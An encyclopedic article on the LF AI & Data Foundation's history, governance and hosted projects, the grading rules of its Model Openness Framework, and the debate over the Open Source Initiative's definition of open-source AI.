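# The LF AI & Data Foundation and its Model Openness Framework

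## The foundation and its projects, 2018 to 2026

The LF AI & Data Foundation hosts open-source projects in artificial intelligence and data. It is a branch of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that looks after jointly written software. In 2024, LF AI & Data published the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how open a released AI model is, which depends on the parts the developer releases and their licences. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its output fits a body of examples, the training data. Someone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model. To check what went into it or build it again, they would also want the training data and the training code. An open licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share a work for any purpose; a work published under a more restrictive licence is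 only source-available. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever the licence says and whatever else the developer withholds. "Open source" is a stronger claim, but people disagree about what else it requires, including whether the developer must release the training data. Openwashing means calling a model open or open source when its licence or missing parts do not support the claim.

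### What an umbrella foundation does for a project

A company that starts an open-source project usually owns the project's name, employs most of the people who work on it and decides which changes go in. Anyone may copy the code, but a competitor still has reason to be wary of building a product on it, because the owner could later change the project's direction. An umbrella foundation takes over the owner's role. Under the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (2018), the trademark of every hosted project goes to a neutral entity, LF Projects, LLC, and each project has its own charter for technical decisions. The donor therefore gives up the name and control of the project, though the code was usually open already.

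In return, LF AI & Data offers its projects staff support for work that programmers tend to neglect: legal matters, marketing, events, trademark management, licence compliance scans and export control filings.

Cailean Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation and found that companies gave up control mostly because they hoped to attract outside contributors, cut their own development costs and influence industry standards. They expected none of this to work while one firm was in charge. Osborne also found that individual developers often championed the donations, so the push did not always come from management.

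### From LF Deep Learning to LF AI & Data

The foundation began on 26 March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation. Its ten founding members were AT&T, Nokia, Huawei, ZTE, Amdocs, Tech Mahindra, B.Yond, Baidu, Tencent and Univa (Linux Foundation, 2018). At least six of them ran telephone networks or sold equipment and software to companies that did. The first project, Acumos, came from the same industry. AT&T and Tech Mahindra contributed the initial code for this platform, which was for managing AI applications and sharing models. Users built an application in a visual editor, could offer it to others in a marketplace, and exported it as a container, a self-contained package that runs on a public cloud or a company's own machines (Linux Foundation, 2018).

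Acumos aimed to be the place where people share models, but Hugging Face, a private company, took that role, and most open-weight models now appear there first. The foundation announced a second release of Acumos in June 2019 and a third in November. In 2024 the LF AI & Data wiki still listed it as a graduated project, the highest rank, but by March 2026 it was missing from the sixty or so projects that the Linux Foundation described on its analytics site. Acumos seems to have faded without a formal end.

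LF Deep Learning became LF AI between February and June 2019, judging by the names used in LF AI & Data's *Press Releases*. On 26 October 2020 it merged with ODPi, a five-year-old non-profit that had worked on standards for big-data software, and took its present name. The Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020) reports that LF AI had 25 members and 20 projects on the day of the merger. ODPi brought two more projects: Egeria, which handles descriptions of data, and OpenDS4All, a set of teaching materials for data science. Ibrahim Haddad, LF AI's executive director, argued that several of LF AI's projects were already data projects.

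### Members, votes and stages

LF AI & Data charges companies $170,000 a year for premier membership, or $150,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Fees for general members depend on size and range from $10,000 for a small firm that already belongs to the Linux Foundation to $60,000 for a non-member with 5,000 people or more. Universities and other non-profits can join free as associates.

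The membership fee buys votes, at least under the 2018 charter. Each premier member appoints one person to the governing board, which approves the budget and the projects. General members together elect one board member for every ten of them, up to three, and associate members elect none. The Technical Advisory Council handles technical matters. Each premier member has a vote on the council, as does each project that the council and the board have admitted to it. The Linux Foundation holds the money and takes an overhead fee of 9% of the first million dollars received each year and 6% of the rest. On receipts of $3 million, the fee would be $210,000.

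Projects move through three stages, and the requirements LF AI & Data sets are mostly about the community around the code.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Fits the foundation's mission, extends a hosted project, or intends to apply for incubation |
| Incubation | Contributors from at least two organisations; a technical steering committee; a sponsor among the members; 300 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub; a silver badge for good development practice; a vote of the technical council |
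| Graduated | Contributors from at least five organisations; 1,000 stars; a gold badge; a steady flow of changes for 12 months; a collaboration with another hosted project; two-thirds of the technical council and a vote of the board |

A project that fails the vote for the stage it requested can get a second vote for the stage below, according to a 2020 LF AI & Data draft of the procedure. Nothing in the table concerns how well the software works, so graduation is not a review of the product. A graduated project is one that several organisations maintain and that would probably survive if its founder left, which is useful to know before depending on it.

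Haddad ran the foundation through its years of fastest growth. When Meta handed over its AI framework PyTorch in September 2022, the Linux Foundation also made him director of the new PyTorch Foundation, AIwire (2022) reported. GOTC's *Special Guests Conference Guests*, the speaker list of a 2023 open-source conference, still listed him with both titles. Mark Collier, a co-founder of the cloud software project OpenStack, now holds both posts. He explained his move to the PyTorch post in *Why I'm Joining the PyTorch Foundation* in February 2026. He also took part in the Open Source Initiative's work on defining open-source AI.

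In mid-2026, LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* listed Brad Topol of IBM as chair of the board and members from Intel, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Databricks, Huawei and ZTE, with Futurewei and Neo4j representing the general members. It also listed people from Futurewei and IBM as co-chairs of the Generative AI Commons, the working group that wrote the Model Openness Framework.

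The foundation had 40 members in December 2020 (LF AI & Data, 2020). In June 2026 its front page listed more than 2,920 contributing organisations, a much looser category than members, along with 67 projects and 100,000 contributors (LF AI & Data). The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data*, a page of its analytics site, showed 72 projects and 54,480 contributors in March. The difference of five projects may be due to bookkeeping, because the 72 include at least four archived projects and an entry for the foundation itself. The gap in contributors is too wide for that explanation, and the two counts presumably define contributors differently. The analytics site also gives a "software value" for each project, but this is a poor guide to importance, since it puts ONNX, with 8,039 contributors, at $51 million and DocArray, with 309, at $439 million.

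### What the foundation hosts

ONNX has the most contributors of any project in the foundation and is a good example of why rivals want a neutral owner. Microsoft and Facebook started it in 2017, and it joined LF AI in November 2019, directly as a graduated project. Developers build models in one of several frameworks and run them on many kinds of chip. Without a common format, someone has to write a converter for every pairing, so five frameworks and eight kinds of chip need 40 converters. With a common format, each framework needs one exporter and each kind of chip needs one importer, which makes 13 converters in all.

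The format represents a model as a graph. Each node is an operator from a predefined list (such as multiplying two matrices, adding, or setting negative numbers to zero), and each connection carries an array of numbers from one operator to the next. The file stores the graph, the weights and the version of the operator list, so that a program reading it can interpret each operator correctly. The program then replaces each node with code suited to its own hardware. The list keeps growing, and ONNX 1.21, released in 2026, brought it to version 26 and added support for two-bit numbers. An ONNX file has everything a user needs to run a model, but it need not contain any information about the training data or training code, so an outsider may be unable to rebuild the model.

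Milvus, a database for searching by similarity, came from the start-up Zilliz, whose founder, Charles Xie, chaired the governing board at the time of the ODPi merger. Another program first turns each image or passage of text into a long list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. Milvus then finds the stored lists nearest to a query's list. Chatbots that look up documents before they answer often work this way.

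Egeria and OpenLineage deal with records about data. Egeria gives a company's separate data tools a common way to exchange descriptions of the data they hold. OpenLineage, which the start-up Datakin began, is a standard for logging each processing job with the datasets it read and wrote, so that an engineer can trace a suspicious number to its origin. Both are aimed at business data in general, but a developer who wanted to document where a model's training data came from would need similar records, which are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

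IBM gave three toolkits in 2020, and they became the practical side of the foundation's Trusted AI Committee. AI Fairness 360 computes measures of bias in datasets and models. A simple one is the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision:

P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

If a model approves 45% of loan applicants from group A and 60% from group B, the result is −0.15. Zero would mean equal rates. The toolkit also includes methods for shrinking the gap. AI Explainability 360 collects techniques that show which features of an input led to a prediction. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make errors, and tests defences against them. This toolbox reached the graduated stage, while the other two projects were still in incubation in 2024.

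The committee itself published eight principles in February 2021: reproducibility, robustness, equitability, privacy, explainability, accountability, transparency and security. They are so broad that a company could endorse all eight without changing much. The toolkits at least produce numbers that people can dispute, but they were designed for models that classify and predict, and they suit models that generate text less well. The Generative AI Commons later addressed generative models in its Responsible Generative AI Framework.

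From 2024 the new arrivals were mostly about generative AI. The Open Platform for Enterprise AI (OPEA), which Intel initiated, entered the sandbox in April 2024. It supplies ready-made designs for business applications, such as a chatbot that searches company documents, in which a firm can swap one supplier's model or database for another's. A year later IBM contributed three projects at once, which the foundation announced in the Linux Foundation's *AI Workflows Get New Open Source Tools to Advance Document Intelligence*. Data Prep Kit cleans text for training. Docling converts PDFs and other office documents into structured text that a language model can use. (The Linux Foundation's analytics site has Docling as a project for recording endangered languages, which is simply wrong, and a warning about relying on such catalogues.)

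BeeAI, the third project IBM donated, lets developers find, run and combine AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It came with the Agent Communication Protocol, a common format for messages between agents built by different teams. Google had created a protocol for the same purpose, A2A, and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. By the end of August, the BeeAI team had agreed to merge its protocol into A2A. Keeping two competing standards would have defeated the purpose of both, and the merger was probably easier because the Linux Foundation already hosted both projects.

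However, hosting a project doesn't guarantee that it will attract many contributors. At the 2018 launch, Tencent promised Angel, a system for training very large models across many machines, and Baidu promised EDL, which adjusts how many machines a training job uses while it runs. Both projects joined the foundation, but by March 2026 Angel had 483 contributors and EDL had 56.

### Chinese members and American export rules

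Four of the ten founding members were Chinese, and the ride-hailing company DiDi joined in August 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, joined as an associate in 2020. WeBank contributed FATE, a system that lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

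In 2024 the foundation's three main chairs all worked for Chinese-owned companies. Its table of elections lists Junping Du of Huawei as chair of the board, Vini Jaiswal of TikTok as chair of the technical council and Richard Bian of Ant Group as chair of outreach. By mid-2026 all three chairs worked for American companies. Huawei and ZTE kept their board seats, and Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, also had one. The 2018 charter let only one company in a related group appoint or nominate a board member, so either the board has since amended the rule or the foundation does not count Huawei and Futurewei as related.

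The newest Chinese project is AIRSEAI, robot software from the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society. It is the foundation's first project in embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical machine. *向世界开源"机器人群体智能"，深圳具身智能开源项目AIRSEAI加入Linux Foundation* (刘, 2026), a Shenzhen News report, described three planned generations: a single robot that runs reliably, then two-armed handling that improves with data, then different robots working together. Liu Shaoshan, who started the project, said China wanted to contribute basic software as well as robot bodies. The institute promised to open the source code and documentation in stages. In the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026), published on 26 August, Collier presented the project as a way to break down proprietary silos between robot makers.

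Meanwhile, the United States has long tried to keep technology from some of the same companies. In April 2018, three weeks after the foundation's launch, the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a ban it lifted that July. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company anything the export regulations cover. Open-source work could continue because those regulations have long excluded software published for anyone to obtain without restriction. Encryption code is a partial exception, since the publisher must first notify the government by email for some of it. This is one reason the foundation's services include export filings.

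The exclusion covers only what is already public, so an engineer who privately sends unreleased code to a colleague at a listed company can't rely on it. It doesn't cover chips or other hardware. Holding open technical meetings and keeping public code archives is therefore a legal safeguard as well as a matter of principle. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would similarly have left published model weights alone while controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the department announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule.

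### The Linux Foundation's other AI bodies

LF AI & Data is the oldest of the Linux Foundation's AI bodies, but the biggest donated projects no longer go to it. When Meta gave up control of PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build their models, the project got its own foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA on the board beside Meta. It has also grown in China. Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined at its highest membership level in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The US Commerce Department had put Cambricon on the Entity List in 2022.

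The same thing happened with agents. The Agentic AI Foundation started in December 2025 with the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, and projects from Block and OpenAI. Within a year it had 10 projects and more than 300 members, according to the Linux Foundation's November newsletter (2026). It had far fewer projects than LF AI & Data, but several times as many members as LF AI & Data had at the end of 2020. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for protecting AI systems, began under NVIDIA in July 2026 and had moved to the Linux Foundation by early September. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wondered why NVIDIA hadn't put it there from the start, since other companies would contribute more readily to a group that wasn't run by a single supplier.

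Of these bodies, the Appia Foundation comes closest to grading. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it in June 2026 to turn general international standards for AI into criteria that an assessor can test. Nemko Digital, a founding member, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens among the other founders, and the members write the specifications themselves. Appia's criteria are meant for auditing whether an AI system is safe and trustworthy, while the Model Openness Framework covers only what a developer has released and under which licences.

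## The Model Openness Framework of 2024

LF AI & Data (2023) launched the Generative AI Commons on 21 September 2023 and promised a framework for assessing how open a generative AI project is. The group also planned to host language models, tools and datasets, and to influence AI legislation. By December it had more than 100 active members and was developing the framework as one of its first products, according to VentureBeat's *Linux Foundation advances open source vision with Generative AI Commons*.

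Matt White, the group's director, wrote *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) with Haddad, Osborne and others. They objected that many developers called a model open source although its licence restricted how people could use it, as the licence for Meta's Llama 2 did. They also objected that most developers left out parts that an outsider would need to understand the model, audit it or reproduce its results.

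*The Model Openness Framework* first appeared in March 2024 and went through two revisions that October. The first revision added the Model Openness Tool, a website that applies the framework to particular models. The Generative AI Commons then condensed the paper into a list of requirements, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), dated 17 December. The October paper and the December specification contain the working rules. A later version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. That version's abstract describes the same three tiers and adds a mention of OpenMDW, a newer licence meant to cover a whole model release.

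### Why completeness and openness are separate

The Model Openness Framework treats openness as a yes-or-no property. A component is open if it has an open licence, and a licence with any restriction on use, however reasonable, does not count as open. Completeness comes in degrees, because it measures how many of the components the developer has released.

An earlier scale of AI releases had put two language models, BLOOM and GPT-J, in the same "open" category. The first version of "The Model Openness Framework" objected to this because BLOOM's licence restricts some uses and GPT-J's does not. If one scale measures both licensing and documentation, a developer can make up for a restrictive licence by publishing more documentation.

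The Model Openness Framework uses a fixed list of components for each class instead of a calculated score, and a developer has to supply everything required on the list. On a simple count, a developer who released 14 of the 17 components would score 82%, even if the three missing ones were the architecture, the final weights and the intermediate weights, and nobody else could run the model.

However, the lists don't measure quality. Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who edited the specification and co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, has a stricter idea of completeness. According to Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, each element should be thorough, self-contained and usable without further resources. The grading procedure doesn't test for this. The specification recommends that a model card cover intended uses, risks and evaluation, but the developer only has to publish a card, of any length, under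 an open licence.

### The three classes

The classes run from III, the least complete, to I, the most complete. Each includes everything in the class before it.

| Class | Components it adds | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose; build a product on it; fine-tune it; optimise it |
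| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools (optional) | Understand how the training worked; check benchmark claims; make the model run more efficiently |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate weights; model metadata (optional) | Analyse and audit the model from end to end; reproduce a similar model; explore the data |

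The architecture is the neural network's layout, which the developer has to publish as code. A model card describes a model's uses, performance and risks, and a data card summarises what a dataset contains and how it was collected. Inference code runs the finished model. Intermediate weights are copies saved during training, which let researchers see how the model changed.

The framework does not include inference code until Class II, although nobody can use a model without it. In practice, users of a Class III model rely on a standard software framework that already supports the architecture. Class III does include the final optimiser state, the data a developer needs to resume training where it stopped, which these users will probably never touch.

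Class II makes benchmark claims much easier to check. Anyone with the weights can run a public benchmark on a Class III model, but scores often depend on details such as the wording of the prompts. With the developer's own scripts, a tester can tell a false claim from a difference in method. Developers who used a widely available benchmark can name it and its version instead of republishing the data.

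The specification describes Class I releases as sufficient to reproduce "a similar model", not necessarily an identical one. An exact copy would be hard to produce because training involves random choices and rounding differs between machines.

The right-hand column of the table shows what the components and licences permit, but a particular user may not be able to do all of it. *When Openness Fails* (2025) separates the properties of a release, such as its licence and available parts, from what people can actually do with it, and argues that the first don't guarantee the second. This applies to the MOF because even if the developer of a very large model published all its training code and data, a university without thousands of chips couldn't repeat the training. The university could still read the code and search the data, which is enough for many kinds of audit.

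### Licences for code, data and documentation

The Model Openness Framework sorts the components of a release into code, data and documentation, and recommends licences written for each type. A developer therefore can't follow all its recommendations by putting one software licence on the whole release.

| Material | Accepted licences |
|---|---|
| Code, including the architecture | Any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), such as Apache 2.0 or MIT |
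| Weights | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0; other open data licences and OSI-approved licences also count |
| Evaluation data and metadata | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0; CC-BY-4.0 and other open data licences also count |
| Training and other datasets | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0; any licence, or none, also counts |
| Reports, papers, cards and evaluation results | Preferably CC-BY-4.0; other open content licences also count |

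The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licences. CC-BY-4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse a work if they credit its author. Sample outputs should have no licence where the law allows.

CDLA stands for the Community Data License Agreement, which the Linux Foundation introduced in 2017 because software licences were poorly suited to datasets. It came in a permissive version and a "sharing" version, which required anyone who shared the data, with or without changes, to do so under the same terms. Version 2.0 of the permissive licence, released in 2021, allows people to use, change and share the data, provided they include the text of the agreement when they share it. It places no obligations on the results of analysing the data, including models trained on it.

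The Model Openness Framework recommends this licence for weights because it considers weights to be data, produced by a training program rather than written by a programmer. Most permissive software licences don't refer to data directly or address the right to modify and redistribute a model's parameters. The paper warns that a developer could exploit this gap by waiting until a model was popular and then demanding royalties, though it admits that this is an untested legal grey area.

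The worry seems somewhat overstated. A developer who labelled the weights "Apache 2.0" and encouraged people to build on them would have trouble persuading a court that the label meant nothing. The Model Openness Framework accepts OSI-approved licences for weights despite this worry, so a model with Apache 2.0 weights can reach any class.

The rule for documents is easier to break by accident. The default licence on the preprint server arXiv lets the site distribute a technical report but doesn't give readers the right to adapt it. On a strict reading, a report posted under that licence would not count, and the model would not qualify for any class unless a research paper under an open licence took the report's place.

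The framework turned out to be hard work for developers. Osborne listed the problems in slides that SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, published in November 2025. Developers have to choose a suitable licence for each item, and the licence files end up scattered around the release. Most users don't understand what the licences imply, and they might not notice if the licence on one item changed. *For Approval*, the August 2026 request for the OSI to approve OpenMDW, reports similar confusion among academic researchers who wanted to adopt the framework. The researchers asked for one licence covering everything.

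### How a release gets its class

The developer does the grading, in six steps:

1. List every item that went into making the model, with its location, version and licence.
2. Match each item to one of the framework's components. Several items may belong to the same component.
3. Check that each component has an accepted licence.
4. Compare the result with the lists for the three classes and find the highest class whose requirements the release meets.
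5. Create a file called MOF.JSON, in a format that programs can read, which records the model's details, its class, and the location and licence of each component.
6. Declare the class and display a badge for it, which the Model Openness Tool supplies.

The developer is supposed to leave a component out of MOF.JSON if its licence is not open. This keeps the file simple, but a reader can't tell from it whether the developer withheld the training code or published it under a restrictive licence.

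The class rule is easy to state formally. Let S be the set of components that the developer has released under accepted licences. Three sets of requirements build on one another:

- R₃ = architecture, final weights, technical report (or research paper), evaluation results, model card, data card
- R₂ = R₃ plus training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data
- R₁ = R₂ plus research paper, datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate weights

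The Model Openness Framework puts a model in the most open class for which it has released every required component under an open license. Class I, the most open, requires 14 components, Class II requires 10, and Class III requires 6. A model missing even one of the Class III components has no class. The three optional components don't affect the result.

Suppose a developer releases a language model's weights and architecture under Apache 2.0, and its technical report, evaluation results and model card under CC-BY-4.0, but releases no data card or training data. The release has five of the six components in R₃, so it is unclassified. Apache 2.0 still lets anyone download the model, change it and sell a product built on it. A model whose licence bans commercial use would also be unclassified, so a user can't learn much from the absence of a grade.

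The developer then adds a data card, and the model moves into Class III. Users have the same rights over the weights as before, but they now also have a description of the training data. Under the specification, the developer could even have put this description in the model card.

The developer next publishes the training code, the evaluation code and the evaluation data. The model stays in Class III because Class II also requires inference code. Once the developer publishes that too, the model reaches Class II. An outsider can then rerun the benchmarks and study the training method, but can't repeat the training on the same data.

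Finally, the developer releases the datasets, the preprocessing code, the intermediate weights with their training logs, and a research paper. These are the last components the model needs to qualify for Class I.

If the developer now changed the licence on the weights to forbid their use in surveillance, for example, the model would drop from Class I to no class at all. It would rank below a Class III model with no public training data, although a researcher studying how training data shapes a model would learn far more from the restricted model. The Model Openness Framework accepts this result so that a grade means people can use the model freely. The ranking can mislead someone who only wants to inspect a model.

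The rule is less clear when the restrictive licence is on a component that only a higher class requires. Suppose a Class III model also comes with training code licensed for non-commercial use only. The model still meets every requirement of Class III, and the instruction to leave such components out of MOF.JSON suggests that it keeps its class. But under the licence check, a model with incompatible licences "cannot be classified", though the developer may remove a component and accept a lower class. If this strict reading is right and the training code disqualifies the model, the developer would get a better grade by deleting the code than by letting academics use it. The lenient reading, in which the model stays in Class III, makes more sense and matches the formal rule above.

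### Contradictions in the text

The most important contradiction is about training data. *The Model Openness Framework* accepts datasets for Class I under any licence or none in its table of classes, but states in its list of limitations that the framework requires data to have an open licence. The first version's limitations section had a similar sentence, so this one may be a leftover. LF AI & Data's specification resolves the contradiction by adopting the looser rule. Developers must provide the datasets, but an open licence is only recommended. Le Hors's slides of May 2026 still stated that every component must have an open licence.

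The Model Openness Framework makes this exception for a practical reason. Most of the text used to train language models is under copyright, and a developer can't grant an open licence for other people's work. If Class I required an open licence for training data, very few large language models could reach it.

As a result, "Open Science" guarantees access to the data but not permission to reuse it. A Class I release can therefore contain a component that isn't open under the paper's yes-or-no definition. Someone who wants to check whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data, or how often a group of people appears in it, mainly needs access. Someone who wants to train a new model on the data has to copy it, and may need permission from the copyright holders or an exception in the law. A company planning to do this needs to read the dataset licences even if the model has a Class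 I badge.

Developers may also link to curated raw datasets hosted elsewhere if they publish the preprocessing code, though those links could stop working. They should document any limits on sharing due to privacy. It is unclear whether a hospital that withheld patient records and explained why could still claim Class I.

There is a smaller inconsistency in the number of components. The paper gives it as 17 in one place and 16 in another. Its licence table has 16 entries, while its 17 numbered descriptions include the MOF.JSON configuration file, which it also describes as additional to the 17. The specification reaches 17 without the file by counting the final and intermediate weights as two components. Le Hors counts the weights once and adds the file, which also makes 17.

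Published descriptions of the framework differ on the number of components. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, LF AI & Data's own summary, lists 16. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists 17 items, 15 of which are components from the model's development. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives a total of 17 but lists only 16, and some of those, such as usage documentation, are not in the framework.

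The total doesn't affect a model's class, which depends on the lists. Whether the configuration file is required might matter more. The October paper requires it, but the specification recommends it in two places and requires it in a third, so a developer who leaves it out can't be sure of complying.

### Limits the authors acknowledge

No central authority checks a developer's claims before the badge appears, so the framework relies on developers to be honest and on the public to spot and dispute false claims. According to the paper that introduced the framework, developers who misrepresent a model can expect their reputation to suffer. This might deter a large company whose models attract close attention, but it offers little protection to someone choosing an obscure model that nobody else has examined.

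"The Model Openness Framework" also leaves open whether a developer had the right to train on copyrighted material, treating this as a question for courts and legislators. It encourages developers to use data they are authorised to use, but whether they do so does not affect the grade. Class I, which requires developers to release their training data, may make the problem worse, since a country's law might allow training on a copyrighted book but not republishing it.

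The framework doesn't cover safety, bias, security, privacy, performance testing or the model's provenance. A developer has to publish evaluation results to reach Class III, but the results can be poor, and the developer chooses what to test. A model that gives dangerous advice can therefore be in Class I. *The Model Openness Framework* argues that outsiders can audit an open model more easily. The data and code do help with an audit, but the badge doesn't show whether anyone has done one.

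## The dispute over defining open-source AI, 2024 to 2026

A model's class under the Model Openness Framework (MOF) doesn't determine whether the model is open source. The OSI was drafting a definition to answer that question while the Generative AI Commons worked on the framework. The OSI released the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024, with a checklist that uses the MOF's components.

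### Drafting the definition

The Open Source Initiative opened the drafting to the public in October 2023. Two months later, attendees at a session at AI.Dev, a Linux Foundation conference, worked on an initial proposal, according to an account for LF AI & Data by two participants, Ofer Hermoni and David Edelsohn. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part in the whole process, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

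The OSI hurried because of regulation. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, describes a public session with the board the day after the OSI released its definition. Sayeed Choudhury, a board member, said that regulators had begun to use the term "open-source AI" without defining it. He called the definition stable but not permanent. Nithya Ruff, who ran Amazon Web Services' open-source office, pointed out that not everyone agreed with it.

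While the OSI was still drafting the OSAID, Haddad proposed two definitions on the LF AI & Data site. Under the first, an "open source AI model" must release its architecture, its weights and information about its training data, all under licences without restrictions. It doesn't have to release its training code, which the OSAID requires. Under the second, an "open science AI model" must also release its training data and all its code, under the same kind of licence. This is stricter than the MOF's Class I, which accepts datasets that have no open licence. Haddad expected the foundation's community model projects to meet the first definition.

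### What the OSAID requires

The OSI's older definition, for software, requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. A model has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can read its weights and see what to alter. The Open Source Initiative settled on three requirements that together let people use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose:

- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms the OSI approves.
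- **Code:** everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Under the third requirement, developers must provide information about the data rather than the data itself. They must describe all of it, including any that can't be shared, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it. Developers who call only the weights "open source" must still supply the code and data information behind them.

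The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter about training data than the organization's definition of open-source AI. It divides the data into four kinds: open data, public data that people can inspect but perhaps not redistribute, data they can obtain or buy, and data that nobody can share. It requires developers to share the open data, while the definition only requires them to list public data and where to get it. The board adopted the definition, so the looser rule presumably applies.

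The Open Source Initiative published a checklist for reviewing models, based on the March 2024 version of the MOF. It describes the definition of open-source AI as a threshold within the MOF's range of classes, but that threshold doesn't line up exactly with the boundary between any two classes.

| Component | Where the MOF puts it | OSI checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, final weights | Class III | Required |
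| Technical report, data card | Class III | Count towards the data requirement |
| Model card, evaluation results | Class III | Optional |
| Training and inference code | Class II | Required |
| Evaluation code and data | Class II | Optional |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Class II, optional | Required |
| Data preprocessing code | Class I | Required |
| Research paper, datasets | Class I | Count towards the data requirement |

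A Class II model without its preprocessing code therefore fails the OSI's test. A model with excellent data information and all its code, but no model card, could pass the test and have no MOF class. A Class I model will nearly always pass, but to find out whether a model with a Class II or III badge does, a reader has to look for the preprocessing code and read the description of the data.

The OSI warns that the checklist is a learning tool and fits generative AI better than other kinds. When volunteers tested the draft definition on real models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI doesn't treat these results as certifications and doesn't plan to review individual systems, so no official body can confirm a developer's claim to meet the OSAID.

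### A yes-or-no test or a scale

OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues for a single threshold, because people either have the freedoms to use, study, modify and distribute something or they don't, and a gradient would let developers obscure which is true. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, made a similar point in 2025 when he said that Linux and BSD have quite different licences, yet both are open source. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on the OSI's board, gave the practical reason at the 2024 session. People adopt open-source software easily because they know at once from the label that they have the freedoms they need. If the label came in degrees, they would have to go back to reading every package's terms.

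The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) argues that this worked for code but doesn't work for models, of which code is only a small part. Of the 68 models it surveyed, 28 were closed, 20 had weights under restrictive licences and 20 had weights under OSI-approved licences. None qualified as open-source AI. RedMonk asks whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the 16 notable open releases it sampled came with the data information the OSI requires.

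These counts show that the leading developers choose not to meet the definition, but it can be met. Five models passed in 2024, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article compared the situation to the early days of open source, when few people had the computers and compilers to work on software either.

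Mozilla and Columbia University took a third approach in 2024, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. Their framework describes how open each part of an AI system can be and why someone might want it open. It covers the finished product as well as the model inside it. A version appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The framework sets no minimum standard for openness. This makes it useful for describing a release precisely, but a procurement officer who needs a yes or a no would have to set their own threshold.

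Governments then tried to combine a scale with a threshold. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) declared that the openness of AI "is not binary" and proposed four labels:

| Label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts some uses | Not required | Not required |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible |
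| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required in full |

All four require the weights and the code to run them. The G7's "Open Weights" is narrower than the everyday term "open-weight", which also covers models with restrictive licences.

OSI staff spent three months helping to write this non-binding text, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026). That wasn't necessarily a retreat from Maffulli's position, because openness can come in degrees while "open source" remains a fixed threshold. The MOF similarly grades completeness but applies a yes-or-no test to each licence. The remaining disagreement is about where to set the threshold, mostly with regard to training data.

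### Whether developers must release the training data

The case for requiring training data starts from an analogy with software. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) called the data the "source" and training the step that compiles it into a program. On this view, a model without its data is like a program without its source code, however generous the licence. The Free Software Foundation, whose four freedoms the OSI adapted, said in October 2024 that it couldn't call a machine learning application free unless the training data respected those freedoms too. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, but would still call the application non-free.

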